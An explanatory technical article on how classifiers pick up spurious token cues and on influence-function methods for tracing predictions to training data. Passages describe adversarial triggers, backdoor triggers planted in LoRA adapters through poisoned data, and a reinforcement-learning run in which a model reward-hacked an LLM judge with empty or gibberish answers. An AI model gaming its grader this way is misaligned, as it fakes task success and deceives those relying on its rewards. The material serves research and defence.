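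Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\gamma$ is the threshold, on a logarithmic scale, for how strongly a token must favour a label to count. With 10,000 training texts, 10,000 uninformative tokens and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, practically no tokens will pass the threshold if each occurs in 100 texts, but about 570 will if each occurs in only 10.

A fragment occurs at least as often as any word that contains it, so the labels of the texts it appears in are less likely to be lopsided by chance than those of the texts containing the whole word. But when they are lopsided, the effect extends to other words that share the fragment.

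### When the embeddings are frozen

Developers sometimes freeze the embedding table during fine-tuning. In the simplified classifier, $e_{\text{oft}}$ then stays where it is and training moves $u$ instead. Because of the "##oft" in the toxic tweet, the contribution of any token $t$ changes by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\; e_t \cdot e_{\text{oft}}$$

Freezing the embedding table does not prevent the model from associating "##oft" with a label. The association now also spreads to every token whose vector points in a similar direction, including tokens the tweet did not contain. A real model has many layers between the table and the output, and these can learn a more selective response.

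Experiments with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) confirm that a model can learn a cue without changing its embeddings. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and trains only the small matrices $A$ and $B$. Their inner dimension, called the rank, sets how much the fine-tuning can change. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several language models this way on texts with a planted cue, and the models came to rely on it.

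*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined which tokens have similar representations inside a classifier. In classifiers trained on data with spurious correlations, the representations of spurious tokens were misaligned with those of genuine tokens, the words that do bear on the label.

### How context can cancel a fragment's effect

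A weak cue such as a single fragment changes the label only when the other words in the text leave the classifier close to undecided. Suppose "##oft" adds 0.5 to the toxic score. If the rest of the tweet gives a score of −3, the fragment raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.05 to 0.08 and the label stays the same. If the rest gives −0.2, the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.57 and the label flips.

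Unlike the simplified classifier, real models can also change what a fragment contributes according to its neighbours. To test how far information mixes between a word's fragments, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, trained small classifiers to predict a word's grammatical features from the vector of one fragment. They took the vectors from two multilingual relatives of BERT. In Finnish, the ending of a noun marks its case, so the last fragment should be the informative one. In the lowest layers, classifiers using the last fragment were up to eight times as accurate as those using the first. The gap shrank in higher layers, where each vector contains information from its neighbours. Even in the sixth of multilingual BERT's twelve layers, however, the classifiers identified the case 90.7% of the time from the last fragment and only 33.0% from the first.

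The problem is smaller in English than in many other languages because tokenizers split English words less often. The two models' tokenizers split 14% and 17% of words in English, compared with 67% and 53% in Finnish.

### Splitting the same word in two ways

A direct test is to keep the word and change only the split. Hofmann and colleagues collected words with prefixes and suffixes from Amazon reviews, scientific papers and Reddit, and trained BERT to classify each word on its own, for example as typical of physics or of computer science. They trained 20 copies with the usual WordPiece splits and 20 with splits between prefixes, stems and suffixes, using the same vocabulary for both.

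| Word | Correct class | WordPiece split | Probability of correct class | Split by word structure | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antimicrosoft | Computer science | anti, ##mic, ##ros, ##oft | 1.3% | anti, -, microsoft | 93.6% |
| inkinetic | Physics | ink, ##ine, ##tic | 3.5% | in, -, kinetic | 98.3% |
| applausive | Positive | app, ##laus, ##ive | 2.9% | applause, ##ive | 84.7% |
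| overseasoned | Negative | overseas, ##oned | 21.9% | over, -, seasoned | 95.6% |

With two classes, a model that got no information from the fragments should give probabilities near 50%. The 1.3% for "antimicrosoft" means that the fragments led the model to predict physics confidently. They may have occurred mainly in physics words during training, which would fit the mechanism above, but the experiment does not show where the association came from. The source is easier to guess for "superbizarre", a negative word from which WordPiece produces a fragment that BERT associates with "superb".

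Hofmann and colleagues chose these extreme cases because the two versions disagreed about them. Over whole datasets, the better splits raised the F1 score by 1.5 to 3.7 points. For words that occurred more than 500 times, WordPiece did about as well or slightly better, presumably because the model had already learned their meanings in pretraining. The comparison is also limited because the models were trained separately and each word appeared alone, without a sentence that could have helped correct the error.

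There are therefore few firm cases involving fragments. Hofmann and colleagues list nine words that BERT consistently misclassified with one split and classified correctly with the other. These cases show that a bad split can produce a confident error. None of them shows the whole mechanism, in which the model learns to associate a fragment with a label from one word in the fine-tuning data and then applies that label to an unrelated word containing the fragment.

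Other evidence is only suggestive. When researchers divided influence scores among tokens, fragments of the name "PeopleSoft" emerged. The neighborhood analysis produced a list of naturally occurring spurious tokens, which human annotators checked. For Amazon reviews, the list includes "reck", which looks like a piece of "reckless" but could have come from several words. Uncommon names and dialect spellings are plausible sources of spurious fragments because tokenizers are likely to split them, but a split alone is no evidence that a fragment decides a prediction.

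### Larger models and unfamiliar splits

Researchers have since given larger language models ordinary text with the words split in unusual places, which changes the sequence of tokens but not the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the prompts of 20 benchmarks at random. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Some individual drops were large, such as Llama's fall from 86.2% to 67.0% accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions.

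Splitting text into tokens differently can also improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

They traced the robustness to instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to answer requests. Models that had only been pretrained seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing nonsense.

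English is a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Averaged over six tasks, random splits reduced performance by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen 3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces. Even in English, models were more likely to get a question wrong when its words were more fragmented.

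Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, describe language models as surprisingly brittle, which seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the task. Random splits cut the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8% on questions about the letters inside words, but they lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a general benchmark, only from 54.8% to 51.2%. Fine-tuning on varied splits made the smaller model's accuracy nearly constant, probably because it could no longer depend on one particular sequence of tokens.

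These experiments change the splits throughout the prompt, so they measure how much a model depends on its usual tokens but cannot identify a fragment that acts as a cue for a label. They do suggest that recent models often recover a word from unfamiliar pieces. If so, fragments should mislead these models less often than they misled BERT, at least in English.

### Whole words that settle a prediction

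The evidence is much stronger for whole words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to search the vocabulary for universal triggers, which are short sequences of tokens that push a model toward a chosen output whatever text they are added to. A single word was enough to do this to a classifier. Their triggers cut accuracy on SNLI's entailed pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%.

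Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, looked for decisive words already present in the text. They took a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI and hid the tokens of an input one by one, starting with the least important, until the predicted label changed. The tokens still visible just before the change were a candidate cue. They then counted how often the model predicted the same label for inputs containing those tokens in ANLI, a dataset of examples written to be difficult for models.

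| Words in the hypothesis | Predicted label | How often on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| never | Contradiction | 80.3% |
| soon | Neutral | 64.1% |
| is, always | Neutral | 60.8% |
| not | Contradiction | 55.0% |

A high percentage alone does not prove that the model relies on a cue, because many hypotheses with "never" are contradictions. Haraguchi and colleagues also compared the model's F1 score on pairs with each cue to its score on ANLI as a whole. The score was 55.6 points lower for "not", so the model was often wrong when the word appeared, but only 9 points lower for "never". The percentages also show the effect of context, since the model predicted a label other than the one associated with "not" in 45% of the pairs that contained the word.

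### Adding a token to fine-tuning data

Cues are hard to separate from the rest of the text in a natural dataset, so Mateos Salles and colleagues planted their own cue. They inserted a randomly generated date, such as "2014-09-25", only into training texts with one label. They call this a single token, but many tokenizers would split it into several. Because the dates varied, the models had to learn a pattern rather than one fixed string.

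In the strongest version of the experiment, researchers put a date in every training text with the chosen label. They fine-tuned a model on these IMDB film reviews, then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, positive and negative. The model assigned 98.7% of the test reviews to the label that dates had accompanied in training. When the researchers put the dates with the other label instead, the model assigned 98.0% to that one. The base model had split the same reviews 56% to 44%.

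They also tried weaker correlations, putting dates in only half of the training texts with the chosen label. In one set of runs, dates made up 10% of each affected text. They reported the gap in accuracy between test reviews with dates, inserted in the same pattern as in training, and the same reviews without dates.

| Model | Parameters | Gap at rank 1 (points) | Gap at rank 64 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
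| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The gaps understate the effect of the dates. The accuracy figure weights the two labels equally, and only half the reviews with one label contained dates, so those reviews make up a quarter of the average. A gap of 20.1 points therefore means that the dates corrected the prediction for at least 80% of the reviews that had them.

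A small gap does not prove that a model ignored the dates either. If Llama 3 already classified 96% of these reviews correctly, dates could raise the average by at most one point, even if they would have misled the model in a review with the opposite label. Large models can also have large gaps. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points, so dates corrected its predictions for at least 49% of the reviews that contained them. A model of that size should not normally misclassify half of the reviews with one label, so it had probably learned to treat a missing date as a sign of the other label.

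A higher adapter rank generally increased the gap when each text contained a single date, but usually reduced it when dates made up 10% of the text. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a larger adapter can pick up a faint cue, but can also learn the real task when the cue is strong. The position of the dates made little difference, and country names and HTML tags had similar effects.

Cleaning the data by having a language model paraphrase the texts helped only partly, reducing the share of successful manipulations from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing removed markup, but dates and names often remained because they could be read as part of the content. In one test on SST-2, the planted tokens "10%" and "Amazon" remained 80.5% of the time, and manipulation succeeded in 85.2% of cases.

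An attacker could use the same method deliberately. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a hidden trigger in a LoRA adapter, the small file of added weights that fine-tuning produces. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of these files, and users often install them after only a quick check.

### Why models learn frequent, simple features first

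A date is a poor guide to whether a review is positive, so one might expect training to favour the words that express an opinion. The size of the training steps explains why the date can win early on. Suppose a classifier has one weight per feature, all starting at zero, so that every prediction begins at 50%. If a feature occurs in a share $q$ of the texts, and a share $a$ of those have the positive label, the first step changes its weight in proportion to

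$$q\,(2a - 1)$$

A token that occurs in half of the texts, 90% of them positive, gets a value of 0.4. A word that occurs in only 1% of the texts, all of them positive, gets 0.01. The frequent token's weight grows 40 times as fast, although the rare word is a more reliable sign of the positive label.

Once the model uses the frequent token, it learns other features more slowly, because examples it already gets right contribute little to each training step. If the token alone raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.95, the example contributes a tenth as much to learning its other features.

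Features that combine several words have a further disadvantage because several weights must grow together. Suppose a feature affects the score through the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$, both starting at 0.1. A small gradient step changes the product in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 0.02$, whereas it would change a single direct weight in proportion to 1, so the combined feature starts growing 50 times more slowly. Pretraining reduces this disadvantage because a pretrained model already computes many features that depend on several words and may only have to connect them to the labels.

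The date experiment fits this account. Mateos Salles and colleagues trained the smallest model for different lengths of time. As before, half of the texts with one label contained dates, which made up 10% of each of those texts.

| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 (points) | Gap at rank 16 (points) | Gap at rank 64 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

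After 500 steps at rank 1, dates corrected the model's predictions on at least 80% of the reviews that had them. Without the dates, the model must have misclassified at least 80% of these reviews, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to use the date but very little about how people write reviews with that label. By 30,000 steps, dates corrected only about 21%, so the model had learned to classify many more of the reviews from their other words. Longer training also removed most of the difference between ranks, so for this model, high ranks appeared robust largely because they learned faster.

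As the model gets better at the real task, it makes fewer errors that a date could correct, so the gap shrinks even if a date still has the same influence on the score. The decline therefore does not show that the model unlearned the date.

Hofmann and colleagues' experiment gives indirect support by testing the opposite case. When they split words into meaningful pieces, so that the tokens themselves revealed more of the answer, BERT reached its best performance in fewer passes over the data.

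### Reward models and judges

Single tokens can also mislead reward models, the large models that grade other models' output. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those based on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

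The models overvalued frequent tokens, and even models from the same developer ranked the answers differently. One Gemma-based model gave its top scores to words like "love" and "felicity". It scored both "pathologist" and "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful responses led the models to penalise any mention of certain groups. One-word answers isolate a token's effect from everything else, but they don't show how much the same token would matter in a long response.

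Language-model judges do a simpler task, which is to classify a response as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges responses with no content. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge marked correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All of the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

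| Response | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 89.0 | 88.5 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| "," | 86.6 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| ":" | 90.8 | 89.2 | 24.4 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| "Solution" | 90.5 | 82.2 | 40.1 | 29.3 | 5.9 |

The judges seem to fail in two different ways. GPT-4o almost never accepted a comma but accepted a colon in a quarter of cases, so its errors depended on the specific character. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B accepted nearly everything, including a blank, so no particular token can be responsible. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from Qwen's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, its average rate of false acceptances on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. When Qwen could see the question, it may have solved the problem itself and compared its own solution with the reference.

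Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen 2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and made few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were using reinforcement learning to reward a model for responses that a judge accepted, but the model stopped solving problems and started producing phrases such as "Thought process:". *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar decline on mathematics problems. By step 167 the model was writing gibberish that the judge accepted, and from step 169 it received full reward for empty responses.

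Further training can make judges more resistant. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these sentences incorrect. They added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the result. Its average false acceptance rate across five benchmarks fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, and it still agreed closely with human judgements. Most of that improvement probably came from the ordinary examples, because an earlier judge trained from the same model on those alone had a rate of 1.1%. The added sentences mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, using a hardened judge reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42.

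## How influence scores trace a prediction to training examples

Suppose a classifier labels a harmless tweet toxic, and a developer suspects that one particular training tweet is to blame. The developer can check by deleting that tweet, retraining the classifier and seeing whether the prediction changes, a method called leave-one-out retraining. Checking every tweet in a training set of 10,000 would take 10,000 training runs, so influence scores estimate the effect of each deletion using a single trained model. The usual starting point is *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which adapted a technique that statisticians had used since the 1970s, mostly on small linear models.

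### Deriving the influence function

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in this average, and deleting an example reduces its weight to zero. Koh and Liang treat the weight as something that can change gradually. They add a small amount $\epsilon$ to the weight of example $i$, which gives new optimal parameters:

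$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ R(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell_i(\theta) \right\}$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the model trained without example $i$. The derivation gives how fast the optimum changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$.
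2. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_i = 0$. Here $g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the example's gradient, and $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
3. Solving for the rate of change gives $\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i$.
4. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the text whose prediction needs explaining (the test text), and $g_t$ its gradient. By the chain rule, $\frac{d\ell_t}{d\epsilon} = -g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i$.

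The influence score is this last quantity with its sign reversed:

$$I_i = g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so their score is positive when an example raises the test loss. Han and colleagues reverse the sign and compute $\ell_t$ against the predicted label, so a positive score means that the example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, and a negative score means that the example opposes it. All scores below follow this second convention, even where the original paper uses the opposite sign.

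Deleting example $i$ should raise the test loss by about $I_i/n$. If a tweet in a training set of 10,000 has a score of 500, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.05. This would lower a confidence of 0.88 to $0.88 \times e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.84.

### A case small enough to check by hand

In a small example, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model has one parameter $\theta$, which is its guess for every number. Under half squared error, $\ell_i = \frac{1}{2}(x_i - \theta)^2$, the best guess is the mean, 3. The gradient for each number is $\theta - x_i$, which is −3 for the number 6 at $\theta = 3$. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$.

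The formula gives $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon = -1 \times (-3) = 3$. Deleting the 6 means $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the predicted shift is $3 \times (-1/4) = -0.75$. The true shift is −1, because the mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

The exact optimum for any $\epsilon$ shows where the difference comes from:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{3 + 6\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The influence function approximates this curve with a straight line that matches its slope at $\epsilon = 0$, which is what "first-order" means. The line doesn't account for how deleting the number 6 changes the loss's curvature. The 6 raised the guess, but it also supplied a quarter of the curvature. Without it, the curvature falls from 1 to 0.75, so the true shift is $-0.75/0.75 = -1$.

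For a mean of $n$ numbers, the predicted shift is $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, so with 10,000 numbers the error is negligible. For rare tokens, the error can be large. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each token, fitted by squared error, and "##oft" occurs in five training tweets and is the only token in them. Only those five tweets determine its weight, so deleting one removes a fifth of the curvature, and the formula predicts only 80% of the true shift. Adding thousands of tweets without "##oft" would not reduce this error.

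The scores also depend on the test loss. If the test value is 4, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1.

| Number deleted | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.25 × 2 = −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The 6 moves the guess toward 4, while the 1 and the 2 move it away. The predicted change for the 6 is half the true change, because the test loss also curves as the guess moves away from 4. The ranking is still correct, which is mainly what a search for influential examples requires.

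The four scores add up to zero because the training gradients cancel out at a minimum of the training loss. If training stops early, as it usually does for BERT, the gradients no longer cancel out, and the scores may all be too high or too low by the same amount. Han and colleagues remove this shift by rescaling the scores for each test text to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled scores are relative, so an example with a slightly negative score can still weakly support the prediction.

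### What the inverse Hessian does

The gradient $g_i$ gives the direction and strength of an example's push on the parameters. How far the parameters move also depends on the other examples, which Koh and Liang describe as their "resistance". If the average loss rises steeply, a small move is enough to balance the push, but if the loss is nearly flat, the parameters move a long way. Dividing the push by the curvature gives the distance. With many parameters, this division becomes multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

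One can always choose a set of perpendicular directions $v_j$ in which the curvatures $h_j$ act separately. The score is then a sum over directions:

$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{(g_t \cdot v_j)(g_i \cdot v_j)}{h_j}$$

Two texts get a high score if their gradients agree in directions with low curvature, which few other training examples constrain. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) compare this to TF-IDF, a weighting from text search in which a shared rare word counts for more than a shared common one. They show that for a simple bag-of-words model, the influence function is a form of TF-IDF.

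They also tried this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences looked more alike without the inverse Hessian, presumably because all English sentences have much in common. Including it made each paraphrase stand out more clearly as the match for its original. Twenty sentences are a small sample, but the result suggests that the inverse Hessian gives less weight to what most texts share.

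### Damping

Step 3 of the derivation requires the loss to have positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, because training often stops before the minimum and their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. Zero curvature in a direction makes the score infinite, and negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

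The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, which mainly shrinks the very large moves that the formula would otherwise predict in directions with little curvature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 91, while the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 2 barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.498.

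Adding a small $\lambda$ cannot make a strongly negative curvature positive. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, recent work therefore often replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss function but treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. It has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

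With these changes, the score no longer approximates retraining from scratch. According to Klochkov and Liu, it approximates a small update that starts from the trained model and penalises moving its parameters or outputs far. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, the inverse does little more than divide by $\lambda$, and the ranking is the same as for the plain dot product $g_t \cdot g_i$.

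### How LiSSA avoids forming the Hessian

BERT has 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $10^{16}$ entries. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimate in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that storing it would take around 12 petabytes. Influence methods need only the vector $s = H^{-1} g_t$, not the whole matrix. The score of any training example is then the dot product $s \cdot g_i$.

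Computing the product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector $v$ also takes much less work than computing $H$ itself. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and software can compute it in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient. The remaining problem is how to use products with $H$ to compute a product with its inverse.

Koh and Liang used LiSSA, an algorithm that *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced for training models. It relies on the geometric series. For a single curvature $h$ between 0 and 1,

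$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

If $h = 0.5$, the running total is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The same series works for matrices. Starting from $s_0 = g_t$, LiSSA repeats the update

$$s_j = g_t + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\right) s_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of the curvature matrix from a small random batch of training examples. The factor $\alpha$ scales the curvatures down far enough for the series to converge, and multiplying the final result by $\alpha$ undoes the scaling. Koh and Liang used the plain Hessian in their version and sampled one example at a time. For a model that classified digits, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each.

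The total converges slowest in directions with low curvature. If the curvature $h$ is 0.001, the total after 100 steps is about 96, while the correct value is 1,000. Stopping there has the same effect in that direction as a damping of about 0.009. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit damping and finds that good scores depend on the low-curvature directions it suppresses.

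LiSSA's settings are therefore hard to choose by trial and error. Its updates are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on a simple quadratic function, and Klochkov and Liu used this to derive the settings from the curvature matrix's largest curvature and the sum of all its curvatures. With a damping of 5, they recommend at least 500 steps for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 1,000 and 2,000 for two models with 7 billion. They also show that LiSSA may fail to converge if the batches are too small, but for language models a single ordinary sequence contains enough tokens.

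*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC instead of LiSSA because LiSSA required so much computation. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix has about 348 billion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 590,000 each. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their derivation assumes that EK-FAC finds the directions $v_j$ exactly and errs only in the curvatures. Wang and colleagues point out that EK-FAC's simplifications leave an error that more computation does not remove. They use EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's updates, which reduces the number of steps from thousands to hundreds.

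### TracIn: adding up the effects of training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures how much the test loss fell each time training used a given example. TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

Suppose training uses one example at a time. A step on example $i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, the test loss then falls by $\eta\, g_t \cdot g_i$. In the example with four numbers, suppose the guess starts at 0 and the first step uses the number 6 with a learning rate of 0.1. The guess moves to 0.6, and the loss for the test value 4 falls from 8 to 5.78, a drop of 2.22. The formula gives $0.1 \times (-4) \times (-6) = 2.4$. With a smaller learning rate, the formula would be closer to the actual drop.

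An ideal version would measure the actual drop at every step. Those drops would add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss over training. But it would require knowing the test text during training, and as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, nobody trains large models one example at a time. The practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and evaluates both gradients at each:

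$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\; \nabla \ell_t(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_c)$$

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. They recommend sampling most often while the loss is falling fastest. In an image classifier with deliberately mislabelled training data, an early checkpoint mostly picked out mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one mostly picked out mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times.

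The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step, so the dot product no longer gives the exact first-order effect. LESS, a later method, corrects the gradients using the optimiser's saved state.

TracIn and influence functions can score duplicates differently. If a training set contains two copies of a tweet, deleting one may change almost nothing, so its influence function score should be small. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps it contributed. The difference matters for spurious cues because a cue usually occurs in many training texts. If 500 toxic tweets together teach a classifier to associate "!" with toxicity, removing any one of them would hardly weaken the association.

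### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a prediction into contributions from the training examples without approximating the effect of a deletion. Their method applies to the last layer, where a weight matrix $W$ turns the text's vector $f_t$ into label scores. It requires training that layer with a penalty $\mu \lVert W \rVert^2$ until the gradient is zero. At that point, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples, so $W$ must be a weighted sum of their vectors. The score for label $k$ is therefore

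$$z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ik}\, (f_i \cdot f_t), \qquad \alpha_{ik} = -\frac{1}{2\mu n} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_{ik}}$$

For the cross-entropy loss, $\alpha_{ik}$ is $(1 - p_{ik})/(2\mu n)$ if example $i$ has label $k$ and $-p_{ik}/(2\mu n)$ if it doesn't, where $p_{ik}$ is the model's probability for that label. When $f_i \cdot f_t$ is positive, examples with the predicted label support the prediction and all others oppose it.

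The sum is exact only if the last layer meets these conditions. In an ordinary classifier, that layer needs extra training first, and Garima and colleagues warn that the scores may then not be faithful to the original model. The method also doesn't measure how examples shaped the lower layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this as a disadvantage relative to influence functions, which can cover the whole model.

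### RelatIF and plain similarity

Influence functions tend to return the same few training examples for many different inputs. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) lists the five most supportive training images for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of just 0.51, so many of the images were outliers or mislabelled. Such examples have large gradients and affect nearly every prediction.

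RelatIF divides each score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model. Barshan and colleagues propose two versions:

$$\frac{I_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{I_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}}$$

The first version of RelatIF divides an example's influence score by how far the example moves the parameters. The second divides it by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss. Suppose an outlier would move the parameters by 10 units, at an angle with cosine 0.3 to the direction that helps the prediction, and a typical example would move them by 1 unit, at an angle with cosine 0.9. If the test gradient has length 1, the influence scores are 3 and 0.9, so the outlier ranks first. Dividing by the distance moved leaves only the cosines, so RelatIF ranks the typical example first. In the image experiment, RelatIF returned 26,430 different images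 with an average probability of 0.93.

Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. Outliers are useful for finding labelling errors, but explaining why one tweet was misclassified requires examples specific to that tweet. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) recommends a simpler normalised score, the cosine between $g_t$ and $g_i$, which needs no Hessian.

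The method that requires the least computation ignores gradients and retrieves the training texts whose vectors $f_i$ are closest to $f_t$. Common measures are the dot product $f_i \cdot f_t$, the cosine $\frac{f_i \cdot f_t}{\lVert f_i \rVert \lVert f_t \rVert}$ and the negative squared distance $-\lVert f_i - f_t \rVert^2$. These measures do not use the training label, so they do not distinguish supporting examples from opposing ones. Two nearly identical tweets with opposite labels would get nearly the same score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues stress that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence at all.

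### Fit and similarity

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues showed that the scores from influence functions, representer points and TracIn are all products of the same parts. One part measures how similar the training text and the text being classified are, as represented by the model. The others measure how strongly each text's loss responds to the model's outputs, which depends on how badly the model fits that text.

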